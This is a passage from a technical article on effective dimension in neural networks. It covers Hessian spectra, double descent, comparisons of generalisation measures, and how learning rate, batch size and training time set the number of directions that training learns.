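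Ten steps are far too few to estimate an effective dimension. On Wikipedia text, the weights in Granziol's results imply very roughly 28 strongly positive directions and 22 strongly negative ones. The other 70 billion directions all share a single Ritz value, which was 0.0145 there and 0.0000011 on news text. With $z=1$, that value alone contributes about a billion to the effective dimension on Wikipedia text and about 79,000 on news text.

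Granziol leaves open whether the smaller value is really zero, and compares it with the precision of 32-bit numbers, about 10⁻⁷. But the method's rounding errors grow with the largest eigenvalue. When that eigenvalue is 82,000, the errors are around 0.01, so neither value is clearly different from zero and neither count is meaningful.

Meterez and colleagues trained their own model on 3 billion tokens (word fragments). It had 150 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert text to and from vectors. They computed the products over 10 million tokens and kept all 1,200 vectors, which took about 750 gigabytes across 16 H100 processors. A single random probe was enough, and using 100 million tokens instead made no significant difference. The method also recovered artificial spectra they had constructed in advance. Other groups use much less data. *WinQ* (2026), for example, estimates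 language-model spectra from 200,000 tokens.

For training batches of 1 or 64 sequences, the spectrum had a distinct head of about 8,192 eigenvalues, the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. This resembles the pattern of one outlier per class in image classifiers, since predicting the next token is classification with 8,192 classes. The head's directions lay mostly in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. Below the head was a long power-law tail, spread over the layers roughly in proportion to their size. The tail's shape did not depend on the batch size or on whether each parameter was rescaled as in Adam, the standard optimiser for language models.

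The effective dimension depends mainly on the tail of the spectrum, which had a power-law exponent of about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. In a model with a million parameters, with $z$ set so that exactly 1,000 eigenvalues exceed it, a pure power law with exponent 0.96 gives an effective dimension of about 7,900, and one with exponent 0.65 gives about 28,000. Because both exponents are below 1, the effective dimension grows without limit as the model grows and $z$ stays fixed. With exponent 0.65, a model ten times larger has more than twice the effective dimension, although the same number of eigenvalues exceed $z$.

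Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring a different space. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) studies the Fisher matrix of a model's next-token probabilities with respect to its final internal state. That matrix has only as many rows as the state has entries, typically a few thousand, and one forward pass provides everything needed to compute it exactly. But its effective dimension counts directions in the model's output at one point in a text, and doesn't measure how many parameters the training data have determined.

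## What effective dimension says about generalisation

Counting the directions that the data determine is useful mainly if the count helps predict how a model will perform on new examples. The main evidence that it does comes from Maddox and colleagues, who used it to explain a puzzle called double descent.

In many experiments that train networks of increasing width, the test loss falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, sometimes to below the first minimum. Statistics textbooks predict only a U-shaped curve, because small models miss the pattern and large ones fit the noise. Researchers described the second fall in simple neural networks around 1990, and a 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues made it famous.

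The peak in test error usually lies near the width at which the network can first fit every training example. At that width only a few parameter settings fit the data, noise included, and they tend to have large weights that nearly cancel out. Wider networks can fit the same data in many ways, and training usually ends at one of the less extreme ones.

### Image networks on both sides of the peak

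Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, at a range of widths on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. In another experiment, they varied both the width and the depth of plain convolutional networks. They trained every network for 200 passes through the data, using SGD with momentum, batches of 128 images, an initial learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001. They computed the Hessian from the training images alone, so the effective dimension contained no information about the test set.

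Very narrow networks had low counts. The count was high for networks that could only just fit the training data, and past the peak it fell as width increased, as did the test loss. A low count can therefore mean either that a network is too small to fit the data or that it is large and generalises well. To separate the two cases, Maddox and colleagues compared only networks with a training loss below 0.1.

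For comparison, they also computed three measures that had done well in earlier work. To get the path-norm, they squared every weight, fed the network an input of all ones, added up the outputs and took the square root. The other two measures come from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a randomly perturbed model. For the first, they added random noise of size $\sigma$ to every weight, found the largest $\sigma$ that raised the training error by no more than 0.1 on average, and reported $1/\sigma^2$. The second, a magnitude-aware version, scales the noise to the size of each weight.

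The table gives the correlation of each measure with test loss and with test error (the share of wrong answers). The last two columns are for ResNet18s trained with 20% of the labels corrupted, because without corruption the test loss showed double descent but the test error did not.

| Measure | ResNet18, loss | ResNet18, error | Width and depth, loss | Width and depth, error | Corrupted labels, loss | Corrupted labels, error |
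|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Path-norm | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| PAC-Bayes | −0.84 | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.79 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Effective dimension outperforms the rival measures in every comparison when they are used in their published form. Maddox and colleagues then tried the logarithm of the path-norm, which did at least as well. Including the results for the generalisation gap, the logarithm has the higher correlation in six of nine comparisons. They still prefer effective dimension, because the path-norm has no direct link to the shape of the loss and the result depends heavily on which model sizes one compares. That is a reasonable argument for effective dimension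 as an explanation, but it did not correlate better overall than the logarithm of the path-norm.

Beyond the peak, the test loss mostly falls as the width grows, so any quantity that changes steadily with width will correlate strongly with test loss. For example, the plain PAC-Bayes measure has a correlation of −0.84, which is strong but has the wrong sign. The measure grows with model size because noise of a fixed size per weight moves a network with more weights further. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the typical distance is 10 for a million weights and 20 for four million. The experiment that varies depth as well as width is the better test. In that experiment, networks with equal numbers of parameters had different test losses, and wide, shallow networks had high counts and did badly.

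The count is also limited because it uses only about 100 eigenvalues, roughly one per class, and leaves out the long tail. To check whether this matters, Maddox and colleagues trained small networks of up to 6,000 parameters on a two-spiral problem and computed every eigenvalue. The test loss and the count both showed a double descent as depth increased, and both only fell as width increased.

Part of the fall in the count may also come from the wider networks' confidence, because networks below the 0.1 cut-off can still differ in training loss, and wider ones usually reach a lower loss. If every example has the same cross-entropy, a loss of 0.1 means a probability of about 0.90 for the correct class, and a loss of 0.01 means about 0.99. For two classes, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the Gauss-Newton matrix is then 0.086 and 0.0099, so the more confident network has about a ninth of the curvature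 even if its outputs are just as sensitive to its parameters. Comparing networks at exactly the same training loss would show how much of the fall comes from confidence.

### When lower is better and when higher is better

Datres and colleagues found the opposite pattern from Maddox and colleagues. Among small networks of nearly equal size, those with a higher two-scale count fit better. The findings differ because the studies measured different things. Datres and colleagues averaged over random parameter settings before training to measure what an architecture could do, whereas Maddox and colleagues took the Hessian at the trained parameters to measure how much of that ability the trained network uses.

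Hu and colleagues call these expressive capacity and effective complexity. A model can have high capacity and low complexity, like the earlier 15th-order polynomial with a penalty on its higher terms.

The two-scale reading is useful before training, when the risk is that the network will be too weak to fit a large dataset. Once several networks have fitted the data, the Hessian count is useful for choosing among them. Before then, it would favour networks that have learned nothing, since a model whose output doesn't depend on its parameters has a count of zero. It may also be of little use for pretrained language models, because nobody can predict ordinary text well enough to bring the average loss per token below 0.1, so these models never reach the low-loss regime that Maddox and colleagues studied.

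Some recent work uses the name "effective dimension" for a quantity unrelated to curvature. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) computes the participation ratio of a network's activations, which measures how evenly they vary across directions when the input changes. Across 52 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy and the participation ratio of the final representation was 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for the number of parameters. Both correlations are higher when the same networks process CIFAR-10 images. This does not conflict with the result of Maddox and colleagues, because a network can represent images in many dimensions while its loss is steep in only a few parameter directions. Yadav also reports that adding noise lowers accuracy and calls the relationship causal, but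 noise damages a representation in many ways at once, so the test cannot isolate the effect of dimension.

### Counting parameters by smoothing

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that, outside deep learning, double descent comes from what people plot on the horizontal axis. Their clearest case is an experiment with decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves and predict the average label in each. Belkin and colleagues had grown a single tree until it could add no more leaves, then averaged it with more and more trees. They plotted error against the total number of leaves, and the second descent began exactly where they started adding trees. Curth and colleagues moved the peak by adding trees earlier. When they varied only the leaves per tree or only the number of trees, the error curve was either U-shaped or fell to a plateau.

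Linear regression has a similar but less obvious switch. When there are more features than the $n$ observations, many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm. Curth and colleagues show that this is equivalent to finding the $n$ main directions of variation in the features and fitting one coefficient for each. Extra features improve those directions, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at $n$.

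To replace the raw parameter count, they treat each model as a smoother, meaning that its prediction for an input $x$ is a weighted sum of the training labels. If $s(x)$ is the list of weights, the effective number of parameters for a set of inputs $\mathcal I$ is

$$p(\mathcal I) = \frac{n}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal I}\lVert s(x)\rVert^2$$

A method that averages the labels of the ten nearest training examples gives each a weight of 0.1, and the squares of these weights add up to 0.1. Multiplying that sum by the number of training examples gives the number of effective parameters, which is 100 for 1,000 examples. Copying the label of the single nearest example instead gives 1,000. The formula works for any inputs, so the number can differ between training inputs and new ones.

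The difference matters a great deal in linear regression. Suppose that there are 100 observations and that all the features are independent, normally distributed random numbers. Standard results on random matrices then give the average count:

| Features | Curvature count as $z\to0$ | Smoothing, training inputs | Smoothing, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 102 |
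| 90 | 90 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 100 | 100 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Only the last column rises and falls like the test error in double descent. It measures how strongly noise in the training labels affects a new prediction. A low value does not guarantee a good model. With 10,000 such features, the 100 observations cover about 1% of a typical new input, so the model predicts close to zero whatever the true value is.

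When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the smoothing count for new inputs, the double descent curves for trees, boosting and linear regression became U-shaped. They also tried using the count to choose a model. Among boosted trees of various depths and learning rates that fitted the training data almost perfectly, the one with the lowest count had the lowest test error. Computing the count requires test inputs but not their labels.

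They object to using MacKay's count here because, without regularisation, it stays at $n$ once there are more features than observations. Regularising with a fixed $z$ does not make the count fall either. Adding a feature adds a column $\phi$ to $\Phi$, and so adds $\phi\phi^\top$ to $\Phi\Phi^\top$, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $\Phi^\top\Phi$. Since $\phi\phi^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, none of the curvatures can fall, so the count cannot fall.

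This is hard to reconcile with another result from Maddox and colleagues. They fitted linear models to 200 observations, with 20 informative features and a growing number of noise features, and reported that the effective dimension of the Hessian fell again after the peak. The formula with a fixed $z$ cannot produce that fall. The rank of the Hessian minus its effective dimension peaks when there are about as many features as observations, because some curvatures are then close to zero. Their plot may therefore show that quantity, or use a $z$ that changes with the model.

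The reason for the disagreement is that MacKay's count describes the training inputs. In an appendix, Maddox and colleagues restate a result for a linear model with a correct prior and noise variance 1. If one draws fresh labels for the same inputs, the expected squared error is

$$1 + \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{n}$$

A model that fits all its training labels exactly has $N_{\text{eff}} = n$ and an error of 2 on fresh labels for the same inputs, with one unit from the noise in the training labels and one from the noise in the fresh labels. Curth and colleagues prove more generally that every model that reproduces its training labels has the same error on fresh labels for those inputs. A second descent is therefore impossible on the training inputs and can only occur on new ones.

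The picture is less clear for neural networks. Their Hessian depends on where training ends, so their effective dimension can fall as width increases, as it did for the ResNets. Curth and colleagues leave deep networks for future work, and their own complexity measure requires writing each prediction as an explicit weighted sum of training labels, which is not generally possible for a network.

### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

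Effective dimension is one of many candidate measures for predicting generalisation. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They found that some measures surprisingly failed, while others looked promising.

Their summary scores were averages over many settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that averaging hides failures and that a theory that explains generalisation should hold in every setting it covers. They trained pairs of networks that differed in one respect, such as depth or learning rate, and asked whether each measure predicted which network had the larger generalisation gap. Guessing would be wrong half the time. They ran 1.6 million such comparisons for 24 measures on two image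 datasets. Each measure had at least one setting in which it was wrong every time.

Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Measures based on the size of the weights did best when the learning rate changed. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. The magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure did well when networks went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. When width changed, every measure was nearly always wrong in some settings. Width also had little effect on the generalisation gap. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded the width settings where the difference in the gap was within the noise, which left only 328 of 4,000.

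Dziugaite and colleagues did not test MacKay's count, so how well it would do on their test is unknown. Maddox and colleagues did vary width and depth, the two things on which every measure in the Dziugaite test failed. But they report correlations, and a correlation of 0.94 across a whole family of networks can still go with many wrong predictions about pairs of similar networks. Repeating the Dziugaite test with effective dimension would be informative, because all its networks were trained to the same cross-entropy, which removes the problem of differing confidence.

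Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, ask instead whether a measure stays stable when a small change in training leaves the test error about the same. The path-norm does not. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. With SGD, momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path-norm started at about 100,000 and fell as the amount of data grew. With the Adam optimiser and the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and moved up and down. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error hardly changed. This weakens the case for the path-norm, the main rival to effective dimension, since Maddox and colleagues had used one training recipe for all their networks.

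A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. It ranked the datasets correctly and followed the test error as the training set grew. However, it does not depend on the optimiser, so it cannot reflect any difference that training makes.

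They want anyone who proposes a measure to report three checks:

- how it responds to the learning rate and the optimiser;
- whether it ranks datasets by difficulty;
- whether it stops changing once the training error reaches zero.

Stability on its own proves little. In their scores the raw parameter count was almost perfectly stable, because training does not affect it.

The most favourable recent result for curvature comes from *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), which studies training with a learning rate so large that gradient steps along the steepest directions no longer settle down. The experiment trained three-layer networks to classify MNIST digits with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, without momentum or weight decay. Of the measures compared, one computed from the full Hessian spectrum correlated most strongly with the generalisation gap, while measures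 based on the shape of the parameters' path during training did poorly. This supports using the whole spectrum and not just the largest eigenvalue. However, the measure is not MacKay's count, and the experiment kept the architecture fixed, so it did not test the architecture changes under which other measures failed.

### Outliers and the decision boundary

In a classifier, one way steep directions relate to new examples is through the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes are equally likely. The Gauss-Newton factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so curvature comes mostly from examples near the boundary, and moving the parameters in a steep direction shifts the boundary across them.

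Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, tested this on networks of around 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. In their simplest case, five points lie on a line, and the network separates the two classes with two boundary points. The Hessian has two outlier eigenvalues. The eigenvector of the larger one aligns with the loss gradients of inputs near one boundary point, and the eigenvector of the smaller one aligns with the gradients of inputs near the other. The alignment changes sign as an input crosses the boundary.

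The number of outliers should then depend on how complicated the boundary is, and only indirectly on the number of classes. To get complicated boundaries, Sabanayagam and colleagues started some networks from weights that already fitted random labels, and others from very large weights. On a dataset with three clusters, normal training gave two outliers and the random-label start gave more. They turned this into a measure by taking the share of eigenvectors that align noticeably with the gradients of training examples. Here are the averages over five runs, where a good measure should give normal training the lowest value:

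| Dataset and starting weights | Share of aligned eigenvectors | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clusters, normal | 0.055 | 0.176 | 0.114 |
| Three clusters, random-label start | 0.156 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Three clusters, very large weights | 0.114 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Digits 0, 1 and 7, normal | 0.037 | 6.288 | 3.758 |
| Digits 0, 1 and 7, random-label start | 0.109 | 0.945 | 0.479 |

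The share of aligned eigenvectors correctly ranks the networks by how well they generalise, while the trace and the largest eigenvalue rank them in reverse order. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that the networks that generalised badly needed the most training, and that such measures depend on training length.

The result matters for effective dimension because some researchers use the trace as a stand-in for it. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) does so but warns that flatness does not fully explain generalisation. The trace is proportional to MacKay's count only if every curvature is far below $z$. In the running example, the trace is 111.11 and MacKay's count is 2.50.

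MacKay's count can also fail on these networks. Provided that there are no sizeable negative eigenvalues, the count is at most the trace divided by $z$, which is 0.3 for the random-label network at $z = 0.01$. Its largest eigenvalue alone gives the normal network a count of at least 0.92, so the normal network would look more complex. Only a much smaller $z$ could make the random-label network's extra outliers outweigh its low curvature. Counting outliers relative to the rest of the spectrum avoids this problem, but requires deciding where the outliers end.

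The alignment measure cannot detect a complicated stretch of boundary far from any training example, and it relies on the assumption that simple boundaries are better. Sabanayagam and colleagues built a checkerboard dataset on which one network learned a nearly straight boundary very close to the data, and another learned a more complicated boundary with a wider margin. The second network generalised better, yet the two had similar scores. The measure also requires every eigenvector, which rules it out for large models, and the evidence for it comes from small networks and easy data.

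### Spectra on which curvature criteria fail

Curvature criteria also assume that the spectrum is mainly positive. Gabdullin checks this with the ratio of the most negative eigenvalue to the largest positive one, and considers the criteria usable when the ratio is above −0.6. Image networks trained with SGD or with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, passed the check throughout training, and fine-tuned networks also passed. The 70-billion-parameter language model that Granziol measured on Wikipedia text would fail, with a ratio of about −3.9.

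A model whose spectrum fails the check may still be good. Gabdullin found a mainly negative spectrum in a published vision transformer, an image network built on the same principle as language models. The network had 88% accuracy on the ImageNet training images and 82% on a separately collected test set. In another transformer, trained with an optimiser called AdaHessian, the spectrum changed from mainly positive after pass 86 through the data to mainly negative after pass 87. That network had 49% accuracy on new images, compared with 43% to 54% for the same network trained with other optimisers.

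Gabdullin attributes Hessian spectra that are mostly negative to optimisers that rescale or clip large groups of gradients, because the Hessian calculation then uses different gradients from the ones used in training. This explanation is incomplete because the Hessian depends only on the loss and the current parameters, so rescaling can affect it only by leading training to a different point. Gabdullin also could not confirm that clipping was responsible in the published transformer.

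A subtler failure occurs in networks that train for a long time. Gabdullin kept training a vision transformer after its accuracy had levelled off and compared its spectrum after 100, 250 and 450 passes. The eigenvalues shrank towards zero, while accuracy on both training and new images stayed practically the same. Zhang and Louis want researchers to check for this drift. With a fixed $z$, the shrinking eigenvalues would also lower MacKay's count.

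Gabdullin's ratio is less sensitive to this, since shrinking every eigenvalue by the same factor leaves it unchanged. In one small image network, choosing the pass whose largest eigenvalue was lowest gave 55.4% accuracy on new images, and choosing the pass with the highest ratio gave 56.9%. For the transformer, the figures were 56.4% and 56.8%. These gains are small and come from one network of each type.

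The wider method compares the spectra on the training data and a new dataset, and treats a large difference as a sign of poor generalisation. Maddox and colleagues needed only the training images. Computing the loss on a new dataset requires its labels, which can be used to measure accuracy directly.

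## How the learning rate and training time set the effective dimension

Without weight decay, MacKay's threshold $z$ has no obvious value. But the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the parameters get along each direction before training ends. Adding up this progress over all directions gives a count whose threshold depends on those two quantities.

### How far training gets along each direction

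On a bowl-shaped loss, $t$ full-gradient steps, each with the factor $1-\eta\lambda$, leave a share $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ of the original distance to the minimum along an eigenvector. Training has covered the rest:

$$\text{learned fraction} = 1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, gradient descent reaches the minimum along a direction of curvature 100 in one step, because $\eta\lambda = 1$. Along a direction of curvature 0.01, each step covers 0.01% of the remaining distance, so getting halfway takes about 7,000 steps. The table lists the learned fractions for the running example beside MacKay's shares with $z = 1/(\eta t)$.

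| Curvature | Learned, 100 steps | MacKay, $z=1$ | Learned, 1,000 steps | MacKay, $z=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| **Effective dimension** | **2.74** | **2.50** | **3.73** | **3.49** |

The columns are similar because both formulas depend almost entirely on $x = \eta\lambda t$. The learned fraction is close to $1-e^{-x}$ when $\eta\lambda$ is small, and MacKay's share with this threshold is $x/(1+x)$. Both are about $x$ when $x$ is small and about 1 when it is large. The learned fraction is larger, by at most about 30% once a run has more than a few dozen steps. Stopping after $t$ steps therefore acts much like training to convergence with a weight decay of $1/(\eta t)$, with the starting point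 as the prior mean.

The sum of the learned fractions also shares the ridge count's statistical meaning. For a linear model trained from zero weights with squared error, the prediction along each eigenvector is the learned fraction times the least-squares prediction. The predictions are therefore a fixed matrix times the labels, and the sum is the trace of that matrix.

The effective dimension depends mostly on the product $\eta t$, often called training time. Halving the learning rate to 0.005 and doubling the steps to 200 gives an effective dimension of 2.74 again. Raising the learning rate can replace extra steps only to a limited extent, because the steepest direction diverges above $\eta = 0.02$. At $\eta = 0.019$, 100 steps give an effective dimension of 3.05, and reaching a much higher value takes more steps.

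A neural network's curvatures change during training, so the formula holds only over stretches in which they stay roughly constant. Meterez and colleagues measured how long such stretches last in their 150-million-parameter language model. They saved the model at every tenth of the run, replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation around the saved parameters, and continued training on the approximation. Starting from the halfway point, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the run, and for two of the three batch sizes it failed almost immediately. Starting from the 90% point, it held for 8.4% to 10% of the run, and 10% was the longest stretch they tested. A count based on a fixed spectrum can therefore describe the end of training, but not the whole run.

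### The cost of noise in a single pass

The learned fraction also appears in a theory of how well models trained with SGD predict new data. *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies a linear model trained at a constant learning rate on $N$ examples, using each example once, one per step. The final model is the average of the parameters from every step. Here $H$ is the Hessian of the expected loss, not the training loss, and it may have infinitely many directions. The paper bounds the excess risk, which is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible linear model.

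Part of the excess risk comes from noise in the labels, of variance $\sigma^2$. Zou and colleagues show that this part is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_i \Big(1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^N\Big)^2$$

They then split the directions at the curvature $1/(\eta N)$. Above it the learned fraction is at most 1, and below it the fraction is at most $\eta N\lambda_i$. With $k^*$ the number of directions at or above the cut-off, the sum is at most

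$$k^* + (\eta N)^2\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i^2$$

Zou and colleagues call $k^*$ the effective dimension. Their theorem requires $\eta$ to be below $1/(3\operatorname{Tr}H)$ when the inputs follow a normal distribution. This limit is 0.003 for the running spectrum, so the table's rate of 0.01 would be too high for steps on single examples. With $\eta = 0.002$ and 500 examples, the cut-off is 1 and $k^*$ is 3. The whole expression is 3.01, compared with 2.41 for the exact sum of squared fractions.

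The condition on $\eta$ also keeps the number of directions one pass can learn below a third of the number of examples. If $k^*$ directions have curvature at or above the cut-off $1/(\eta N)$, the trace of $H$ is at least $k^*/(\eta N)$, so $k^*$ is at most $\eta N\operatorname{Tr}H$, which is less than $N/3$ at any permitted rate.

Squaring the fractions matters for spectra with a long tail. In the earlier $1/j$ spectrum, with 1,000 directions above the threshold, MacKay's count was about 6,900 for a million parameters and 9,200 for ten million, while the expression above gives about 2,000 for both. The plain sum measures how closely the predictions follow their own labels, whereas the sum of squares measures how much noise reaches the predictions. A direction with a learned fraction of 0.01 passes on only a ten-thousandth of the noise variance it would pass on if fully learned. Model size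 still has some effect because the trace grows with the tail. To keep the cut-off at the thousandth direction while obeying the limit on $\eta$, the smaller model needs about 43,000 examples and the larger one about 50,000.

A low count is not a goal in itself, because the directions that training leaves unlearned may contain part of the signal. If $d_i$ is the starting distance from the best parameters along direction $i$, this adds a bias of

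$$\frac{1}{(\eta N)^2}\sum_{i\le k^*}\frac{d_i^2}{\lambda_i} + \sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i d_i^2$$

Suppose every $d_i$ is 1 in the running example. Going from 500 examples to 5,000 raises the count from 3.01 to 4.01 and cuts the bias from 1.22 to 0.12. The bound has another term that remains even when the labels have no noise, because each step uses the gradient from a single example rather than the average gradient.

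Zou and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for labels with independent normal noise. The constants are far apart, with a factor of at least 100 between the two label-noise terms, so the theory is reliable on how the risk scales but does not predict its value. The scaling depends on how fast the curvatures fall:

| Curvature of direction $k$ | Excess risk shrinks at least as fast as |
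|---|---|
| $e^{-k}$ | $\log N/N$ |
| $k^{-(1+r)}$, with $r>0$ | $N^{-r/(1+r)}$ |
| $k^{-1}\log^{-\beta}(k+1)$, with $\beta>1$ | $\log^{-\beta}N$ |

In the last case, risk falls so slowly that more data hardly help. All three spectra have a finite trace even with infinitely many directions. But for a power law with an exponent below 1, like those Meterez and colleagues fitted to their language model, the trace grows without limit as the model gets larger. The theorem therefore permits only smaller learning rates for larger models.

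### Comparison with ridge regression

The smallest-norm least-squares solution, which fits the data exactly when there are more parameters than examples, has a similar bound with a different cut-off. A direction counts as determined if its curvature exceeds roughly the sum of all smaller curvatures divided by $N$, so the tail of small curvatures acts as the regulariser. For curvatures that fall as $1/k^2$, the tail beyond direction $k$ adds up to about $1/k$, and the cut-off is a fixed fraction of $N$, so the variance does not fall to zero as $N$ grows. On the same spectrum, SGD's cut-off is at $\sqrt{\eta N}$ directions, and its variance falls as $1/\sqrt N$.

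With the penalty on the summed squared error, the cut-off for ridge regression is roughly the penalty plus the tail sum, divided by $N$, compared with $1/(\eta N)$ for SGD. One over the learning rate therefore takes the place of the penalty. This agrees with the weight decay of $1/(\eta t)$ found above, which applied to the average loss rather than the sum. Zou and colleagues conclude that SGD at a constant rate can perform comparably to ridge regression with a constant penalty. They left open how SGD with the best learning rate compares with ridge regression with the best penalty, which is the comparison a practitioner would want.

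### Risk that does not grow with the number of parameters

Chen, Liu and Tong (2022), in *Dimension independent excess risk by stochastic gradient descent*, extend the idea to other losses, including some that are not convex. For a convex loss without a penalty, their bound on the excess risk of the averaged parameters is

$$\frac{2\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2}{N\eta} + 2\eta r^2$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ is the best setting and $r^2$ limits the variance of the gradient for one example. The number of parameters appears nowhere. It could enter through $r^2$, but in linear regression $r^2$ is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which stays bounded if the curvatures fall quickly enough. Chen and colleagues put the convergence rate at $1/N$, but the second term shrinks only with $\eta$. The best choice of $\eta$ makes the bound fall as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving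 the risk takes four times as much data.

That result assumes that $\theta^*$ has bounded length. If $\theta^*$ is bounded only along each eigenvector, its length can grow with the size of the model, and Chen and colleagues need a ridge penalty and more data. For curvatures falling as $1/j^2$, halving the risk then takes about 16 times as many examples, apart from factors that depend on the logarithm of the parameter count. For non-convex losses, the guarantee covers only runs that stay in a region around $\theta^*$ where the negative curvature is slight.

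Their simulations used linear regression with 500 examples, one per step, a learning rate of 0.02, a ridge penalty of 0.01 and noise variance 1. The number of features $p$ ranged from 250 to 2,500, and the variance of feature $j$ was $1/j^2$. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the excess risk did not increase with $p$, because adding features barely changes the sum of the learned fractions. Ignoring the small penalty, the sum is 5.06 for 250 features and 5.10 for 2,500.

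Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a variance of 1 for every feature. The excess risk then rose with $p$, even over a lower range of dimensions, which they attribute to overfitting. Instability may also have contributed. With normal inputs of variance 1, a step on a single example multiplies the expected squared distance from $\theta^*$ by

$$1 - 2\eta + \eta^2(p+2)$$

leaving aside the label noise. At $\eta = 0.02$ this exceeds 1 for more than 98 features, and the expected squared distance then grows with every step. No single curvature is to blame, because each one is 1 and full-gradient steps would be stable up to $\eta = 2$.

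### How batch size limits the learning rate

*Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) gives the general condition for linear regression. The highest stable learning rate with batches of $B$ examples is the value of $\eta$ that solves

$$\sum_i \frac{\eta\lambda_i}{2B-(B+1)\,\eta\lambda_i} = 1$$

When all $p$ curvatures are 1 and each batch has one example, the solution is $2/(p+2)$, which gives the same limit of 98 features. Every direction contributes to the sum, so many directions of low curvature can lower the learning-rate limit as much as a few of high curvature. The table applies the formula to two spectra.

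| Spectrum | $B=1$ | $B=10$ | $B=100$ | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 0.0066 | 0.0167 | 0.0196 | 0.02 |
| $1/j$, a million directions | 0.137 | 1.19 | 1.96 | 2 |

The solution is at most $2B/\operatorname{Tr}H$, and the limit for full-gradient descent is $2/\lambda_{\max}$. These two limits are equal when $B$ is the effective rank, $\operatorname{Tr}H/\lambda_{\max}$. The effective rank is therefore roughly the batch size below which noise, rather than the steepest direction, limits the learning rate, although it is a poor measure of how many parameters the data determine. It is 1.11 for the first spectrum and 14.4 for the second.

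Batch size affects how many directions a model can learn in one pass through the data. Suppose a model with the $1/j$ spectrum trains once on 100,000 examples. With a batch size of 1 and the highest stable learning rate, the training time $\eta t$ reaches about 13,700, so about 13,700 directions lie above the cut-off $1/(\eta t)$. Batches of 100 allow a learning rate 14 times as high but take 100 times fewer steps, so only about 1,960 directions lie above the new cut-off. In practice, people train below the stability limit because the noise in the parameters would be enormous there.

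### Sharpness rises to the limit

The curvature of a neural network's loss adapts to the learning rate $\eta$ during training, whereas a quadratic has fixed curvature and $\eta$ must be chosen to suit it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues showed this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) by training networks with full-gradient steps and tracking the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

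Cohen and colleagues' basic example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. At a learning rate of $\eta = 2/600$, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, which they call progressive sharpening, but never reached the limit of $2/\eta = 600$. At $\eta = 0.01$ the limit is 200. Just after the sharpness crossed it, the parameters began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic the loss would then have grown without bound, but in the network it began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or slightly above $2/\eta$. They call this regime the edge of stability.

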